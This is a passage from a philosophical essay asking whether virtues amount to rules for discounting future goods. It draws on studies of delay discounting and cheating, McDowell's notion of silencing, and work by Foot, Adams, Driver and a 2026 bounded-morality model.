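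The results across different goods are more mixed. In the 1990s, the psychologist Gretchen Chapman found that people's discount rates for health were a poor guide to their rates for money. Amy Odum has since argued that there is a general trait, because people who discount money steeply also tend to discount food and other goods steeply, though people are usually more impatient about food than about money. Christopher Chabris and colleagues compared laboratory discount rates with diet, exercise, smoking and similar habits, and found a weak link with each individual habit. Impatience about money also differs from impulsiveness. *Delay discounting and family history of psychopathology in children ages 9–11* cites evidence that it does not correlate with other measures of impulsivity.

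A trait can be stable because a person's circumstances are stable. In *Do behavioral drivers matter for healthcare decision-making during crises?*, 78% of a sample of low-income women in El Salvador said they would prefer $10 today to $21.50 in a year. That implies a yearly δ below 0.47 for most of them, but it would be absurd to conclude that most of them lacked a virtue. They answered during the pandemic, when many people had an urgent use for $10. Someone near the minimum they need to live on may look very impatient yet care about next year as much as anyone, as Tannira and Bettencourt's formula showed.

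How much poverty explains is uncertain. *Relative contributions of personality, psychosocial functioning, and executive cognition to individual differences* describes the links between discounting and economic conditions as modest and sometimes inconsistent. In Stockholm, the link between impatience and crime hardly changed when Åkerlund and colleagues left parents' income and education out of the analysis. In the experiments in *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, thinking about poverty didn't make people more impatient, but thinking about poverty for a few minutes is very different from being poor.

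Poor people do not behave noticeably worse than rich people, although we would expect them to if poverty made people discount the future steeply and steep discounting made them worse. PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta-analysis* reports a correlation of 0.065 between social class and helping others, which accounts for less than half of one per cent of the differences between people in how much they help.

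A stable trait may still be trainable, as virtues are supposed to be. Asking people to imagine a particular future event makes them more patient, but usually only for the choice that follows. Parthasarathi and colleagues tried to make the change last by having volunteers practise picturing their goals for four weeks. The practice tended, weakly, to make them *less* patient, and people with vivid imaginations discounted the future more steeply than others. This is a problem for Obdrzalek's suggestion that near pleasures win because people picture them in more detail, unless vivid imaginers also picture the near pleasure more vividly. Watching someone else be patient may work better than imagining the future. In an older experiment that Sebalo and colleagues describe, prisoners who watched somebody else choose larger, later rewards chose them more often themselves for up to a month, which is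 roughly how Aristotle would have expected them to learn.

### Honesty with and without effort

Cheating seems to be a choice between present and future goods, since the money comes before any disgrace. *Episodic Future Thinking about the Ideal Self Induces Lower Discounting* reports that people who imagined their ideal future selves discounted the future less and were less inclined to cheat, and it attributes the reduced inclination to cheat to the lower discounting. But picturing the person they would like to be might equally have made them reluctant to cheat, however much weight they gave the future.

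If honesty means giving later consequences their due despite temptation, passing up easy money should take an honest person some effort. In 2009, the psychologists Joshua Greene (not the Greene who writes on time bias) and Joseph Paxton used a brain scanner to look for signs of that effort. Their participants guessed the results of coin tosses for money. In some rounds they recorded each guess beforehand, and in others they only said afterwards whether they had guessed right, so they could lie. The researchers could not catch any single lie, but they could identify people who claimed to be right far more often than chance would predict.

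Greene and Paxton tested whether honesty takes willpower or comes from the absence of temptation. If it takes willpower, honest people should show extra activity in brain areas associated with control when they admit to a wrong guess that they could have lied about. The honest participants showed no extra activity, as expected if honesty comes from the absence of temptation. The participants who cheated showed extra activity in those areas both when they lied and when they told the truth.

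In 2020, Sebastian Speer, Ale Smidts and Maarten Boksem showed people pairs of pictures, said that each pair had three differences, and paid them for reporting that they had found all three. Some pairs had fewer than three, so anyone who claimed the money for those was cheating. Nearly everyone cheated sometimes, but some cheated far more than others. More activity in the brain's control areas was associated with telling the truth in people who cheated a lot, and with cheating in people who were mostly honest.

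Both experiments were small, and activity in a brain area is an indirect sign of effort. Still, their results fit the distinction Aristotle's followers draw between continent people, who overcome temptation, and people who have none to overcome. Weighing consequences more carefully would probably help Speer's cheats behave honestly. But his mostly honest participants seem to have cheated when they thought about it, perhaps because they noticed that nobody would know.

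## What does virtue contain that a rule for weighing leaves out?

A rule for weighing the future determines how much a later good should count, but it leaves out a virtuous person's appetites, what they consider good, why they care about it and how they feel about giving something up for it. Two people can therefore follow the same excellent rule even if only one of them is virtuous, which defeats the identity claim that a virtue just is such a rule. The justifying claim, that good weighing makes a virtue worth having, is much more plausible because it doesn't require virtuous people to do any weighing.

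### Leaving the pudding without a struggle

Two dinner guests leave the last of their pudding because finishing it would give them a bad night. The temperate guest does this easily, while the continent guest has to resist the desire to eat more. Aristotle thinks the temperate guest has the better character, but a rule for weighing the pleasure now against the discomfort later recommends the same choice to both.

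The philosopher John McDowell offers a deeper explanation of the difference. He thinks that when virtue clearly requires something, the attractions of doing anything else no longer count as reasons for a virtuous person. He calls this silencing, as opposed to outweighing. *Virtuous Construal* (Vigani 2019) illustrates silencing with four women who each see a man unknowingly drop a $100 bill.

| Character | What she sees | What she does |
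|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | A chance to help | Gives it back without a struggle |
| Continent | A chance to help, and a chance to get richer | Gives it back after a struggle |
| Akratic | A chance to help, and a chance to get richer | Keeps it, thinking she ought not to |
| Vicious | A chance to get richer | Keeps it without a struggle |

When a man drops a hundred dollars without noticing, the virtuous woman attends only to the fact that he doesn't know he has dropped it. She can see how much money it is and that nobody is looking, but neither fact gives her any reason to keep it. If somebody suggested keeping it, she would ask why she would do that, and the vicious woman would ask the same about giving it back.

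McDowell's main argument, as Haug (2022) reports it in *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control*, is that if a brave man counts the danger as a reason for running away, it is hard to see why he shouldn't also feel inclined to run. He would then be merely continent, or differ from a continent man only in the strength of that inclination. McDowell adds that weighing can't explain inner conflict. He doesn't see how the pleasure of spending $100 could still tempt a woman who has already counted it in deciding to give the money back. This second argument is less convincing because, as Mele said in reply to Davidson, a thing can attract people more strongly than they think it deserves.

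If McDowell is right, the virtuous person does no weighing in such cases, so a discount factor has nothing to apply to. Someone who values her honesty at $500 will return $100 but keep $1,000, whereas someone who does not count the money as a reason at all will return any amount. An economist could reproduce all of the second person's choices by giving honesty an infinite value, so the descriptive claim would survive. But McDowell makes a stronger claim, that she does not weigh the reasons virtue gives her against other reasons, "not even on a scale which always tips on their side".

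Several philosophers find this unbelievable. Simon Blackburn complained that it gives virtuous people a "god-like nature" that nobody has. Jeffrey Seidman disputed McDowell's claim that nothing a person gives up for the sake of virtue is a genuine loss. He imagined a shopkeeper who can save the business that supports his family only by acting dishonestly, and asked why the man has struggled so hard to keep the shop open if losing it would be no loss. Dishonesty would be a greater loss, but "the lesser of two losses is still a loss".

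Vigani answers that silencing affects only what the shopkeeper treats as a reason for acting. Losing the shop gives him no reason to lie, but he can still mourn it and feel frustrated with the corrupt developer who put him in this position. She also thinks silencing is a fairly ordinary process. People respond to a situation as they interpret it. For example, people who deeply fear rejection tend to see it in ambiguous behaviour and turn hostile. Similarly, an honest person sees the dropped bill as a chance to help. She doesn't think of taking other people's things as a way to get money, so she never sees the bill as a chance to get richer.

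Haug replies that this defence is inconsistent. If losing the shop is really bad, the shopkeeper can see something good in the dishonest option, and if it isn't really bad, he has no reason to mourn. Haug borrows a case from Marcia Baron in which a man arrives at an accident. His wife is in pain but in no danger, and a stranger will die unless the man helps the stranger first. He ought to do that, and he is right to be distressed at leaving his wife. Haug argues that once we allow him this distress, we have no principled reason to deny that he may also want to go to her. Haug concludes that silencing is the wrong ideal for human beings, and that virtue and continence differ at most in degree.

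That seems right about the husband, whom few people would admire if he felt no pull towards his wife. It is less clearly right about the $100 bill. Most dinner guests have never weighed the value of their host's spoons against the wrongness of stealing them, and the honest participants in Greene and Paxton's coin-toss experiment showed no sign of effort when they passed up money. Silencing may well occur when a virtuous person gives up nothing that was ever rightly hers, but not when she gives up something she has good reason to love. Liberti, in *Virtue and Continence*, also finds that Vigani's view runs into trouble when virtue clashes with other things of value.

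The dispute matters less for the pudding, because McDowell claims silencing only where virtue clearly requires something, and Vigani allows virtuous people to weigh reasons elsewhere. If taking the last helping would leave another guest without any, fairness clearly requires leaving it. If it would only cause a bad night, a temperate person may well weigh the pleasure against the bad night, and this is the kind of choice that discounting describes best.

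A difference of degree can still be important. Suppose the last helping would give the continent guest 4 units of pleasure tonight and 6 units of discomfort tomorrow. With a δ of 0.9, the discomfort counts for 5.4, so he leaves the pudding. On an evening when he is tired and his δ falls to 0.6, the discomfort counts for only 3.6, so he eats the pudding. The temperate guest is comfortably full and would get only 1 unit of pleasure from the helping, with the same discomfort tomorrow, so she leaves it unless her δ falls below about 0.17. She is more reliable than he is because of her appetite, not because of how she weighs the future.

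A person would not become more temperate by losing all her appetites. Yuengert points out that in behavioural economics more self-control is always better, whereas a temperate person wants sensual pleasures neither too much nor too little. Chislenko finds the same contrast in *The Brothers Karamazov*, where Father Ferapont is proud of his asceticism, but the truly wise man is Father Zosima, who enjoys his cherry jam.

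### Three Sunday visitors

A rule for weighing the future against the present leaves out motive. Suppose three people each give up every Sunday afternoon to visit the same old man. One is fond of him, one hopes to inherit his house, and one likes the neighbours to see her carrying a cake. Only the first is kind, though all three have a discount factor (δ) of 0.9.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot held that helping people for the sake of a reputation for charity is incompatible with charity. Robert Adams makes a similar idea central to his theory, summarising moral virtue as "persisting excellence in being for the good" (Adams 2010). This means favouring good things in excellent ways, in attitude as well as in action. Bradley explains in a review of Adams's *A Theory of Virtue* that someone who pursues the good for selfish reasons does not meet this definition, even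 if the selfishness has good results.

An economist can fairly answer that the three visitors don't really make the same choices. The second visitor will stop coming if the old man leaves his house to a nephew, and the third will stop if the neighbours move away. The model can represent these differences in motive by giving each visitor different payoffs. But the visitors then differ only in their payoffs and share the same discount factor, so an economist who answers this way gives up the idea that their characters differ in how they weigh the future.

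Feelings are harder to infer from choices. Foot thought that people whose "heart is not in" a kind act may fall short of virtue even when they mean well. She made an exception for those who cannot enjoy helping because of a psychological condition they can't change, and thought such people need more virtue to act well. A fourth visitor might be severely depressed, and a fifth might simply find old people tedious. Neither enjoys the visits, but both keep coming out of duty, whatever happens to the house or the neighbours. The depressed visitor may be as kind as anybody, but she makes the same choices as the bored one.

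Yuengert notes that in standard economic models it also makes no difference whether a person picks the best option herself or somebody else picks it for her. A man whose wife orders his meals, locks up the wine and pays into his pension may have exactly the life that a temperate and far-sighted man would have chosen, without being temperate or far-sighted himself. Yuengert thinks a lion in a zoo is badly off in a comparable way, because it has plenty of food but no chance to act as a lion.

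The philosopher Julia Annas would say that the man also lacks the right history. Annas (2023) describes a virtue as a disposition to think, reason, feel and act in certain ways, which people build through selective and intelligent habituation, learning from others who already have it. The man has had the benefits of temperance without any of this learning.

### What the waiting is for

A rule for weighing the future against the present doesn't determine what is worth saving for. A woman who saves for ten years to pay for her sister's operation may have the same discount factor, δ, and the same savings as a man who saves for ten years to ruin a rival.

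Adams distinguishes motivational virtues from structural ones. Motivational virtues consist in caring about particular goods, as generosity consists in caring about other people's pleasure and wellbeing. Structural virtues, such as courage, self-control, patience and perseverance, are what he calls a matter of "personal psychic strength" in managing one's motives. When the passer-by pulls a stranger out of a burning car, her concern for the stranger belongs to a motivational virtue, and her courage lies in not letting fear stop her.

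Discounting could describe at most the structural virtues, such as courage. Its defenders can accept that limit because the argument for treating virtues as policies never included justice. Chislenko quotes Bernard Williams's remark that virtues like courage "do not themselves yield a characteristic motive". If Williams is right, a discounting rule that supplies no motive isn't leaving out one that courage would supply.

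Foot's account of virtue fits the weighing theory only in part. She held that a virtue is a disposition of the will, that it benefits other people and often its possessor, and that it corrects a bad tendency people generally have. The idea that virtues are correctives suits the weighing theory well, since people are prone to excessive fear and appetite, which courage and temperance correct.

Foot suspected that the traditional list of virtues concentrates too much on pleasure-seeking and neglects faults such as "the unwillingness to accept good things as they come along". Someone with that fault gives the present too little weight, so a corrective rule would have to push some people towards the present and others away from it. But charity and justice correct people's tendency to care less about the good and the rights of others than about their own, and that tendency is unrelated to time.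 Raising a selfish man's δ would lead him to provide better for his own future without making him less selfish.

Foot's view that virtues are beneficial makes a murderer's courage harder to account for. *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, quotes a passage in which she compares courage to a poison. Arsenic is a poison, but it does not always act as one. Likewise, courage "is not operating as a virtue" when a murderer turns it to bad ends. She thought this explained why people will say that a murder took courage but resist calling it a courageous act. One reader objects that a Nazi who sacrificed himself for his abhorrent cause was still exercising the virtue. Another answers that Foot need not deny this, because she says only that courage was not having its characteristic effect.

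Aquinas defined a virtue as a quality that nobody can put to bad use. Ray's *A Fact about the Virtues* contrasts this definition with Foot's remark that hardly anyone sees a problem with virtues showing themselves in bad actions. Foot later held that courage is mastery of fear in the pursuit of good ends. She still allowed that a soldier in an unjust war can perform an act of courage when he saves his companions, because the war's evil end is distant from what he is doing.

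On any of these views, a murderer who plans for months and a surgeon who trains for years can weigh the future in the same way, and the weighing does not settle whether their steadiness is a virtue or works as one. People who agree with Tenenbaum that a burglar can be brave avoid this conclusion, but they have to accept that a virtue can make a bad person more dangerous.

### When acting well is one of the payoffs

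A defender of the model might answer all these objections by adding payoffs, so that the temperate guest enjoys being at peace with her appetites, the kind visitor values the old man's company, and the soldier values acting nobly. Yuengert says that economists usually bring virtue into models of choice in this way, as one more thing a person is trying to get. But a model with enough added payoffs fits any conduct.

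The soldier will face certain death only if acting nobly is worth at least 510 to him. But we infer whether it was worth that much from whether he stands or runs. Choosing payoffs after the fact in this way can also make any value of δ fit what someone does. With a δ of 0.9, the teenager with the model aeroplane should have waited, by a margin of 2.04. If he starts on the tail anyway, we can add 2.1 for the joy of gluing, and his choice is then optimal under the rule.

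A defender of the discounting model can reply that a formula need not predict anything by itself. Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration also fits any motion if we may invent forces to suit, and it becomes useful when we add a separate law of gravity. This is fair, but it means the discounting model also needs a further restriction before anyone can test it.

Two restrictions together would probably be enough. Researchers must estimate the payoffs from evidence other than the choice they are explaining, such as what the person has paid for similar goods before. And δ must stay the same from one choice to the next, so that they can measure it in one choice and use it to explain another.

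The model then rules out some conduct. For the woman with the lump in her neck, going to the clinic was worth −4 today and 10 in two months. If her other choices imply a monthly δ of 0.7, going is worth −4 + 10 × 0.49 = 0.9, so she should ring the clinic. If the benefit came only after three months, going would be worth −4 + 10 × 0.343 = −0.57, and she should stay at home.

If acting bravely is itself a payoff, she gets it when she acts, so its value doesn't shrink when the treatment is delayed by another month. Researchers could test this by comparing many patients who face different delays. If patients ring however long the delay, they are probably not moved by a discounted later good. If they stop ringing at about the delay that their other choices predict, that is some evidence for the discounting model.

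Chapman's results on money and health are not encouraging for such a strict version. Researchers can relax the second restriction by measuring a separate δ for each kind of good, but then a single number no longer describes a person's character.

### Good results without calculation

The justifying claim doesn't depend on what goes through a virtuous person's mind. Many consequentialists, who judge actions and traits by their results, think people often get better results by not aiming at them directly, a view called indirect consequentialism. Peter Railton argued in 1984 that a good consequentialist might visit his wife because she is feeling low, without thinking of the general good, and change how he lives only if he came to think it wrong.

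In *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), Julia Driver defines a virtue as a character trait that systematically produces good consequences, even if the person who has it neither aims at them nor knows about them. For example, she thinks modest people underrate themselves somewhat, which prevents a good deal of envy, and that they could not be modest if they judged their own merits correctly.

On this approach, the kind visitor can come on Sundays simply because she likes the old man, and her kindness can still be worth having because of the good such kindness does over many years. Foot remarked that communities without justice and charity are "apt to be wretched places to live". But these two virtues mostly benefit other people, so anyone who justifies them by their results has to decide how much other people's good counts, as well as how much later goods count.

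Adams objects to treating virtue as merely useful. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtues and Vices* (2020) distinguishes traits whose value lies in promoting some independent good from traits that are valuable in themselves, and Adams thinks virtues are the second kind. His objection is strongest when bad motives have good results. If the greed of bakers reliably made bread cheap, their greed would seem to be a virtue under Driver's definition. The justifying claim can avoid this problem if it is limited to the view that good results are what make it rational to acquire a virtue, whatever makes the virtue admirable.

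Limited time and attention give people another reason to rely on dispositions. Suppose a nurse meets a hundred situations a month that call for patience. Thinking one through takes 1 unit of time and effort and always gives the right answer. A trained habit takes no time or effort but goes wrong five times, and each mistake is as bad for her as spending 10 units. The habit's mistakes are then equivalent to 50 units, while thinking takes 100. If the habit went wrong fifteen times, its mistakes would be equivalent to 150 units, and she would do better to think.

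Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) put a similar idea into mathematics in *Bounded Morality*, for any agent with limited resources, human or artificial. Their standard of right action adds up welfare at every future step, using a discount factor γ that plays the same role as δ. No real agent can work out the whole sum, so each has to simplify by distinguishing fewer people or looking fewer steps ahead. They call the resulting loss regret, which is the difference in value between the best possible course and the one the agent takes.

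They illustrate this with a simulated moderator who has to calm a quarrel among two extremists, two moderates and a go-between who connects them. The moderator can punish only the extremists, or the go-between too. The table gives the value of each option, and values closer to zero are better.

| Steps the moderator looks ahead | Punish the extremists | Punish the go-between too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
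| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

Punishing the go-between at first stops the quarrel from spreading, but the go-between's resentment gradually reaches everyone. A moderator who looks only two steps ahead makes the wrong choice, with a regret of about 0.32. Looking further ahead would prevent the mistake but takes more computation, especially when the moderator has to keep track of many people.

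Kanwal and colleagues treat ethical theories as different ways of reducing computation, with virtue ethics as the extreme case. The virtuous agent in their model doesn't look ahead at all. It follows a learned policy that maps situations directly to actions, because it did most of the computation earlier, during learning. They expect this to work well when there is hardly any time to decide. They call their versions of the theories "deliberately schematic", and they don't train such a policy or measure its regret. Still, a moderator who had lived through enough quarrels might leave the go-between alone without forecasting anything, and do better than a colleague who carefully looked two steps ahead.

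This gives a precise sense to the idea that virtue is a rational policy, but the virtuous agent in the model doesn't weigh the future at all. The discount factor γ is part of the standard an observer uses to score the policy. So the model can support the justifying claim, that a disposition is worth having because it secures later goods with little thought. It doesn't show that the disposition consists in weighing those goods, just as the laws of motion don't show that a good tennis stroke consists in solving equations.

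A learned policy of this kind is not yet a virtue. It covers only actions, so the kind visitor, the greedy one and the vain one could all follow the same policy on ordinary Sundays. It is also "sensitive to context", as Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge. A nurse who learned patience on a geriatric ward may be too slow in an emergency department, and if she never looked ahead, she would have to learn this from her mistakes. Yuengert insists that virtues are not unreflective routines. A truly conscientious person, in his example, can tell when attention to detail has become obsessive.

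The justification is also only as good as the standard it relies on. Kanwal and colleagues take the discount factor γ and the measure of welfare as given and do not argue for any particular moral values. If γ is low enough, the consistent glutton's policy could easily be the one with the least regret.
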